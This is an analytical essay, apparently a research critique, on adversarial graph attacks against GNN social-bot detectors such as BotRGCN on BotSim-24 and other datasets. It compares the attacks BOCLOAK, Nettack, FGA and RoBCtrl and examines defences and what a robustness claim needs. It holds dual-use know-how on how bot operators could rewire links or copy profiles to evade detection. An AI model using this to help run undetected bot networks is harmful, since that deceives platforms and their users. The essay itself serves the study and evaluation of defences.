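| up to 5 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 3.3 |
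| 20 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 22.0 |

A new bot's first edge is its whole neighbourhood, so no other edges dilute its effect. With one edge, the three datasets give nearly the same result. Adding more edges helps a great deal on Cresci-15 and TwiBot-22 but not on BotSim-24, at least until the bot has 20. Each BotSim-24 figure is a possible average of three runs of 50, which makes these figures some of the more believable in the study. The evidence is still indirect, because the edges were random and Mukherjee and colleagues don't say what profiles these bots received.

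I think this experiment is strong evidence against dilution as the main explanation. It suggests that permitted edges are uninformative on BotSim-24 even when they have full weight.

### The edges that the ban removes

A likely explanation is that the ban removes the edge flips that work. The results for BotRGCN support this, since one-flip attacks fail on over half of targets with the ban and on almost none without it. But the ban applies to all three datasets, so something specific to BotSim-24 is also needed to explain why extra flips don't help there.

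The way the dataset was built may give BotRGCN strong evidence that some accounts are human. No human in the data can have replied to a bot, so the training data would show humans replying only to other humans. Receiving a reply from a human would then be strong evidence that an account is human, while replying to one would be weak evidence because bots do that too. On TwiBot-22, thousands of bots have a human follower, so an edge from a human is weaker evidence that an account is human.

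BotRGCN's separate treatment of the two directions makes the difference larger. In the simplified version from the previous section, which gives equal weight to an account's own value, its outgoing edges and its incoming edges, an empty direction counts as zero. Suppose a bot T has replied to ten humans and nine bots and has received no replies. After one layer, its score changes like this:

| Change | T's score |
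|---|---|
| none | 0.316 |
| T replies to one more human | 0.300 |
| delete one of T's replies to a bot | 0.296 |
| T replies to five more humans | 0.250 |
| delete five of T's replies to bots | 0.190 |
| a human replies to T (forbidden) | −0.018 |

The forbidden reply moves the score about 21 times as far as the permitted one because it is the only entry in its average, while the permitted reply is averaged with 19 others. The two would have exactly the same effect on a bot with no edges, and most bots in Cresci-15 have none. Dilution may therefore matter after all, but only for replies in the permitted direction.

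The argument has two weak points. First, bots in BotSim-24 can reply to one another, and if T already has several replies from bots, a human reply is also diluted. The reported average of 19 edges doesn't show how many are incoming. Second, GAT ignores edge direction, yet its one-flip rates also fall sharply, from 51–92% without the ban to 6–7% with it. The figures under the ban are doubtful, which weakens this objection, but it would be serious if they were correct.

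If a human reply has such a strong effect, it's also odd that one unrestricted edge flip works only about half the time. The surrogate has no edge directions, so the code must turn each undirected flip into a directed edge. If half of the flips became replies from humans and one such reply were enough, one flip would succeed 50% of the time and five flips $1-0.5^5=97\%$, both close to the reported rates. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the same reasoning would predict about 50% for one flip on Cresci-15, where the attacks reached at least 95%.

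### A surrogate that can't distinguish directions

The GCN surrogate gives the same score to a reply to a human and a reply from a human. This may not matter much without the ban. Under the ban, however, the surrogate's scores favor links to very human-looking accounts, and the attacker can create only the direction of each link that BotRGCN may largely ignore. An attack could then fail even though a better permitted flip exists, such as deleting one of the bot's existing edges.

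The same surrogate was good enough when any edge could change. That shows it can find useful accounts, but not that it can rank the edge changes the ban still allows. Yang and colleagues say existing graph attacks can't be applied directly to bots partly because bot detectors are black boxes.

On the citation networks, Ngo and colleagues got only marginally different results when PR-BCD optimised its flips directly on defended models instead of on a fixed surrogate. This counts against a poor surrogate as the explanation. However, their experiment did not bar the attack from using one direction of an edge, so a poor surrogate remains a plausible explanation on BotSim-24, where nobody has tested it.

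Vanishing gradients are a much less likely explanation. FGA's gradients can vanish when the surrogate is very confident, but FGA fooled BotRGCN on 56% of targets when it used the same kind of surrogate without the ban.

Nettack's degree test can be ruled out as the general cause, because FGA has no such test and also flips no bots. The test could still stop an individual attack. Mukherjee and colleagues list a rule that ends the search early if no admissible edit remains, so such a bot would keep its original edges and count as a failure. But the test hardly restricts anything on this graph. If the average logarithm of the degrees is about 3.2, adding an edge that takes a bot from 19 to 20 edges and a human from 59 to 60 gives a test value of roughly 0.0000001, far below the threshold of 0.004. Mukherjee and colleagues call this threshold a learning-rate cutoff, apparently misreading "LR",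 which stands for likelihood ratio here.

### Whether the ban came after the search

If the experimenters removed forbidden flips only after each search, an attack that always picked a link to a human could be left with no edits. Its success rate would then be zero, because BotRGCN labels every target correctly on the original graph.

The paper doesn't settle whether this happened, but three details make it plausible:

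- Mukherjee and colleagues say they ran the original code for the older attacks, "only modifying the dataset loaders". That code has no rule about which accounts are human.
- Their list of settings mentions the ban on human followers under BOCLOAK but not under any of the other attacks.
- The setting for PR-BCD says that the graph is undirected, so its search couldn't have allowed one direction of an edge and forbidden the other.

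On the other hand, when they describe the experiment, they state that node editing allows no human follow-backs, without limiting this to BOCLOAK. They also attribute the low rates to the ban shrinking the space of feasible edits, which sounds more like a restriction on the search. The paper links to an anonymous code repository, and the scripts that run the four attacks should show which reading is right.

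Filtering would explain why random edits do better than guided ones. If a random attack picks each account and direction with equal probability, only about a third of its edits on BotSim-24 would be replies from humans and be filtered out. The rest would survive, while a guided attack might lose nearly all of its edits.

Filtering doesn't explain the difference between the datasets, though. Most Cresci-15 bots have no edges to delete, so attacks on them can only add edges, and a filter should discard at least as many edits there as on BotSim-24. Yet all four attacks reach 21–23% on Cresci-15 with five edge flips.

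The results on S-HGN are another problem for the filtering explanation. The attacks choose flips on the surrogate whichever detector they face, so a filter that leaves the graph unchanged for BotRGCN should usually leave it unchanged for S-HGN too. Success on S-HGN should then also be zero, but it is 4–9%. Unlike the GAT rates, the S-HGN rates don't repeat rows from Cresci-15, but none of the four one-flip rates is a possible average of three runs of 50, so I wouldn't reject the filtering explanation based on them.

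A filter might also keep the permitted half of each link and discard only the human's link back to the bot. The graph would change, but the change wouldn't help the bot much. This explanation fits the results better, and it combines filtering with the argument about edge direction.

### Features that rewiring can't change

BotRGCN may detect these bots mainly from their text and profiles. The simulated accounts all run on GPT-4o-mini, and the detector encodes their posts with a language model. If their writing has a recognisable style, rewiring edges will not remove it.

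The experiment with new bots gives this some support. As the number of random edges rises from 1 to 20, the success rate on BotSim-24 shows no upward trend, staying between 11% and 17% against GAT and between 18% and 24% against S-HGN. This is roughly what we would expect if the profile determined the label and these edges had little effect.

Mukherjee and colleagues believe nearly the opposite. They say the accounts in BotSim-24 are hard to tell apart by features alone, which makes the graph structure "crucial". They don't report a detector that uses only features, so their results don't show which view is right.

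One unrestricted edge flip changes BotRGCN's prediction for more than half of the targets, so the detector can't be relying on features alone. It could still rely on features together with replies from humans, and give little weight to the edges that a bot controls. I find this explanation the most convincing because it fits the high success rates without the ban, the very low rates with it, and the new bots that gain nothing from a few extra edges. It hasn't been tested, though, and a filter applied after the search could produce the same zero success rates.

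### How to separate the explanations

The success rate records only whether the label changed, so it can't explain a rate of zero. For each target, an experimenter could also save the edges after the attack, the change in BotRGCN's margin, and the result of trying the best permitted edge flip on BotRGCN itself.

| Explanation | Edges after the attack | Target's margin | Best permitted flip on BotRGCN |
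|---|---|---|---|
| a filter discards the edits | unchanged | unchanged | could work much better than the attack |
| the stored edge passes no message to the target | changed | unchanged for new replies by the target | must change what the target receives |
| existing neighbours dilute the edge | changed | falls slightly | works better on bots with few edges |
| features dominate | changed | falls slightly | rarely works, whatever the bot's degree |
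| the surrogate ranks flips badly | changed | may rise or fall | works clearly better than the attack |

BotSim-24 is small enough to test every permitted single-edge flip. A target can start or stop replying to any of 2,906 accounts, and any of the 999 other bots can start or stop replying to it. This gives 3,905 possible flips per target, or about 195,000 for 50 targets. At a hundredth of a second each, testing them all would take roughly half an hour. If none evaded the detector, the attacks' zero success rate with one flip would be because no single flip could succeed, rather than because the search missed one.

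Two more tests would help to separate the effect of dilution from that of the features. The first is to delete every edge at a target and see whether BotRGCN still classifies it as a bot. If it nearly always does, the features alone are enough to identify these bots. The second is to group targets by their number of outgoing edges and add the same new reply to each one. If dilution is the cause, the margin should move about ten times as far for a bot with one outgoing edge as for a bot with 19.

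## Whether a zero success rate shows that a detector is robust

A zero success rate shows only that a particular search found no edit that worked under its rules, not that the detector is robust. On BotSim-24, Nettack and FGA got no bots past the detector with five edges when humans couldn't reply to the target, but BOCLOAK got 99% of targets past the same detector. BOCLOAK could also rewrite the target's profile, so its result doesn't show whether rewiring alone would work.

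### What a failed attack leaves open

In the seven-account graph, for example, with GCN weights and a budget of one, FGA and GOttack both add T–H3, and the detector still labels T a bot. Someone who ran only these two attacks would report a success rate of zero, even though deleting T–B1 makes the detector label T human.

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of edits the attacker may make, and $M(E)$ the target's margin after edit $E$. The detector is robust on this target if the lowest margin over all of $\mathcal F$ is positive. An attack looks for that lowest margin and usually ends somewhere above it:

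$$L\;\le\;\min_{E\in\mathcal F}M(E)\;\le\;M(E_{\text{attack}})$$

The detector isn't robust on this target if the attack reaches a negative margin. If the attack's margin is positive, the lowest margin that any permitted edit can reach could still be positive or negative. The certificate $L$ is a proven lower bound on the margins the attacker can reach, so no permitted edit works if $L$ is positive.

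Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Mukherjee and colleagues report no certificates, so their results establish a minimum share of vulnerable bots but no maximum.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Computer vision researchers encountered this problem first. Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could easily get around ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Soon afterwards, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and they broke those seven.

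*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022) repeated the exercise for graphs. The researchers sorted 49 published defences by type, picked seven before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each one with full knowledge of how it worked. All seven lost a large part of the robustness that earlier papers had reported, and most did little or no better than an undefended GCN. The seven included GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN, the three defences in the bot study.

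Against SVD-GCN, another of the seven defences, a capable attack can fail for a superficial reason. SVD-GCN simplifies the graph before passing it to the GCN, which removes many of the edges that Nettack adds, so Nettack wastes its budget on them. Adapted attacks that weighted each possible edge by how well it would survive the simplification reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. On BotSim-24, the ban on human replies would have wasted Nettack's budget in much the same way if it removed edges only after the search.

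Newer evidence is more mixed, since PR-BCD's results barely changed when Ngo and colleagues ran it directly on defended models. But even with access to the defended model, an attack may fail because an edge that GNNGuard has deleted provides no useful gradient. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* recommends switching off such filters during the attack's search and restoring the full defence for the final test.

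Attacks that ignore the defence are still somewhat relevant in practice, because a bot operator is unlikely to know everything about a platform's detector. A zero success rate for Nettack suggests that an operator who used it unchanged would probably fail, but a better-informed operator might succeed.

### BOCLOAK's results on BotSim-24

BOCLOAK makes the target resemble a bot that the detector already misses, called the template. The table gives success rates in percent against the undefended BotRGCN, with no new replies from humans.

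| Attack | One edge | Three edges | Five edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four older attacks | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| BOCLOAK, varied templates | 58.2 ± 7.2 | 93.3 ± 1.2 | 99.3 ± 1.2 |
| BOCLOAK, one template for every target | 0.0 | 99.3 ± 1.2 | 99.3 ± 1.2 |

*From Mukherjee and colleagues.*

BOCLOAK also has a zero success rate against BotRGCN, with or without a defence, when it uses a single edge and one template for all 50 targets. With three edges, its success rate against the undefended detector rises to 99%. An experimenter who ran only the single-edge test could have concluded that BotRGCN resists BOCLOAK.

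A shortage of templates may explain the zero success rate. BOCLOAK considers only templates with no more edges than the budget allows, and the average BotSim-24 bot has 19 edges. BotRGCN also misses few bots on this dataset, at most 8% if its F1 score of 0.96 is for the bot class.

Reusing a template also makes the 50 results depend on each other. The targets all have nearly the same profile and links, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. A rate of 0 out of 50 is then little more evidence of robustness than one failed attempt, and the 6% upper limit from the previous section doesn't apply because it assumes independent targets.

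BOCLOAK's success also depends heavily on its settings, including one that controls how closely it matches individual neighbours when it compares two neighbourhoods. On BotSim-24, with the same detector, permissions and budget of five edges, BOCLOAK succeeds on 84% of targets when this setting is 0.01, 99% when it is 0.2 and 18% when it is 1. Mukherjee and colleagues report this kind of test only for their own attack. They list one fixed configuration for each older attack, so some of those attacks might do better with other settings.

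### Unequal permissions

BOCLOAK's result is good evidence that BotRGCN is vulnerable on BotSim-24 to an operator who can change a bot's profile as well as its links, but much weaker evidence about rewiring alone.

The study's settings disable feature edits for FGA, but BOCLOAK copies profiles, which breaks the study's rules. The budget formula counts each changed feature entry as one unit, and a text vector has hundreds of entries, so copying a profile would far exceed a budget of five. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that feature vectors stay fixed, and copying a profile changes them.

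The directed seven-account example shows how much a new profile can be worth. Suppose that T's feature is $x$ instead of +1 and that no edge changes. T's final score is then

$$\frac{7x+1}{27}$$

At $x=1$, this equals the original 0.296. When $x$ is below −1/7, the detector labels T human without any edge flips. The toy detector depends on this feature more than a real one would, so the example exaggerates the effect.

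BOCLOAK also receives the detector's predicted labels, which show which bots the detector misses, whereas the older attacks have only their surrogate. An operator could learn some of this by watching which bots a platform doesn't remove, but could also use that knowledge to improve a surrogate for Nettack.

BOCLOAK's budget doesn't count deletions, which could matter more on BotSim-24 than in the study's TwiBot-22 example. Removing all the old edges of a typical BotSim-24 bot would take about 19 deletions, so an attack with a nominal budget of one could flip 20 edges. However, the published algorithm has no deletion step, so it is unclear whether the attacks on BotSim-24 deleted any edges.

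The study's injection experiment makes this harder to work out. In it, BOCLOAK creates a new account from a template instead of editing an existing bot. If editing removed all the old edges, the two methods should produce similar accounts and similar success rates. With five edges on BotSim-24, however, editing succeeds on 99% of targets and injection on 47%. With one edge, the rates are 58% and 15%. The old edges may have stayed in place and helped the attack, or the two experiments may have differed in another way. Mukherjee and colleagues don't discuss the gap.

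BOCLOAK may also have had more attempts per target than the other attacks, because its algorithm can try several templates on one target and record each one that gets past the detector. If the study counted a target as flipped when any attempt worked, the comparison with attacks that make one attempt would favor BOCLOAK. But the study describes 50 trials and 50 targets on TwiBot-22, which suggests one attempt per target.

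A fairer experiment would run BOCLOAK with only the profile copied, with only the edges changed, and with both. It would also give FGA the same copied profile before its search.

### RoBCtrl and node injection

Other researchers have built attacks specifically for bot detectors, with different assumptions about what the operator controls. RoBCtrl, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2025, uses 200 bots, of which 150 come from the dataset and 50 are made by a generative model that slightly alters real users' features. The attack uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to choose which bots to link to which target accounts. It gets its feedback from a GCN surrogate, not the real detector.

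The RoBCtrl attacker can see all posts, profiles and friendships and some of the labels, but can change only the links of the bots it controls. This limit on control is realistic, but the attacker sees more than a real one probably would. RoBCtrl also has a much larger budget than the attacks on single bots. On Cresci-15, it adds about 2,100 edges, equal to 15% of those in the graph.

The table compares detector accuracy in percent on Cresci-15 and MGTAB, a dense network of 10,199 accounts and 1.7 million edges.

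| Dataset and detector | No attack | Random edges | FGA | RoBCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15, GCN | 91.8 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 63.2 |
| Cresci-15, GAT | 92.0 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 48.2 |
| Cresci-15, GraphSAGE | 95.1 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| MGTAB, GCN | 78.5 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.1 |
| MGTAB, GAT | 73.0 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| MGTAB, GraphSAGE | 85.7 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 83.4 |

*From Yang and colleagues.*

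FGA's small effect on the six detectors that Yang and colleagues tested on Cresci-15 is poor evidence that they are robust. RoBCtrl lowers their accuracy by 29 to 44 percentage points, and even random edges do more damage than FGA against each of the six. FGA is designed to attack individual nodes, so this experiment may not suit it.

GAT's result on MGTAB is also misleading, because although its accuracy barely changes under any attack, 73% of the accounts are human, and a detector that labelled every account human would do equally well. In a second experiment in the same paper, GAT starts at 84.4% on what appears to be the same dataset, and RoBCtrl lowers it to 74.2%. GAT may have seemed robust in the first experiment only because it had learned very little.

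The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with BOCLOAK's success rates because accuracy also falls when a detector labels a human as a bot. This could easily happen when many bots link to that person. Yang and colleagues don't report how many bots passed as human, and they tested no defences.

Node injection attacks add new accounts to the graph. Wang, Qiao and colleagues proposed one against bot detectors in *My Brother Helps Me* (2023) and published a paper on both attack and defence in 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this work as using helper bots for evasion. The operator must create and control the extra accounts but doesn't need any human to follow the target, so a ban on human followers wouldn't rule out the attack.

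Mukherjee and colleagues cite both papers but say nobody had designed a node injection attack for social graphs. They compare BOCLOAK's injected bots only with bots that received random edges. On BotSim-24 with five edges, BOCLOAK reached 47% and random edges 3%, but a comparison with an existing injection attack would have been more informative.

### GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN on BotSim-24

All three defences lower BOCLOAK's success rate against BotRGCN, but they also lower the detector's F1 score when there is no attack. The last two columns of the table below give the estimated share of all bots that would pass as human, including those the detector misses even without an attack.

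| Detector | F1, no attack | Success, one edge | Success, five edges | All bots passing, one edge | All bots passing, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 0.96 | 58% | 99% | 60% | 99% |
| with GNNGuard | 0.91 | 53% | 79% | 57% | 81% |
| with GRAND | 0.90 | 55% | 92% | 59% | 93% |
| with RobustGCN | 0.91 | 55% | 66% | 59% | 69% |

*F1 and success rates from Mukherjee and colleagues, under the ban on human replies. The estimates assume that precision equals recall and that the operator attacks every detected bot.*

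When the attack changes one edge, the extra bots that the defended detectors miss cancel most of the benefit. When it changes five, GNNGuard and RobustGCN clearly help, although most bots still evade detection. How much the defenses lower F1 is uncertain because the scores vary between runs, by as much as 0.14 for RobustGCN.

How much a defence helps also depends on the detector. With GAT and S-HGN, none of the defences lowers BOCLOAK's five-edge success rate by more than three percentage points.

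The study may have weakened GRAND and RobustGCN by placing them after the detector's own layers, so a misleading edge affected the account's vector before either defence could act. GNNGuard removes suspicious edges before they reach those layers. The results therefore apply to these particular combinations, and a detector built around RobustGCN might do better or worse.

One of the RobustGCN results doesn't make sense as a measure of robustness. With five edges, BOCLOAK succeeds on 66% of targets under the ban but 44 ± 19% without it. Removing a restriction can't make the best available attack weaker, because every edit that was possible before is still possible. Either the unrestricted search missed successful attacks that were available to it, or one of the figures is wrong.

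### What a claim of robustness would need

A convincing evaluation of robustness should specify what the attacker can change and apply the same rules to every attack. It should report results for edge changes and profile changes separately, because a detector could resist one and fail against the other. Deletions should count toward the budget, and every attack should get the same number of attempts.

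The attacks also need to use what the attacker knows about the detector. With a budget of one edge flip, the strongest possible test is to try every permitted flip on the detector itself, as *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* did in its attacks on single nodes. This would take little compute on BotSim-24, which has roughly 3,900 permitted flips per target. But there are about $7.6\times10^{15}$ ways to choose five of those flips, too many to check, so larger budgets need a good search with settings tuned for each attack.

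Random edits under the same rules are a useful check on that search. An experimenter should count a target as vulnerable if any attack, including random edits, flips its classification. The share of bots counted this way is a better lower limit on the share that are vulnerable than the success rate of any single attack.

Only a certificate can rule out edits that nobody has tried. The lower limit of 0.111 on T's score in the directed seven-account example is a simple one. It assumes that T can start or stop following any accounts, in a network of any size, but can change nothing else. T's first-layer value is then at least (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. The average for the accounts it follows can't be lower than −1, and the value of B1, its only follower, stays at 1. Averaging these three numbers gives

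$$\text{score}_T\ge\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13-1+1\right)\approx0.111$$

The detector therefore still labels T a bot, whichever accounts T follows. The proof covers every such edit without testing any of them, but it doesn't apply if the attacker can make other edits, such as making B1 stop following T.

For a real detector, a certificate has to account for learned weights and ReLU steps, so the bound may be too loose to be useful. Even if the bound were negative, the detector could still be robust.

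Adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked graphs, may improve robustness but doesn't prove it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest training on edits that a bot operator could realistically make, comparing each account's neighbourhood with typical human and bot neighbourhoods, and using behaviour that is hard to fake over a long period. They didn't test any of these ideas. Testing them would also require new attacks, because an attacker who knew about the new defence could adapt to it.
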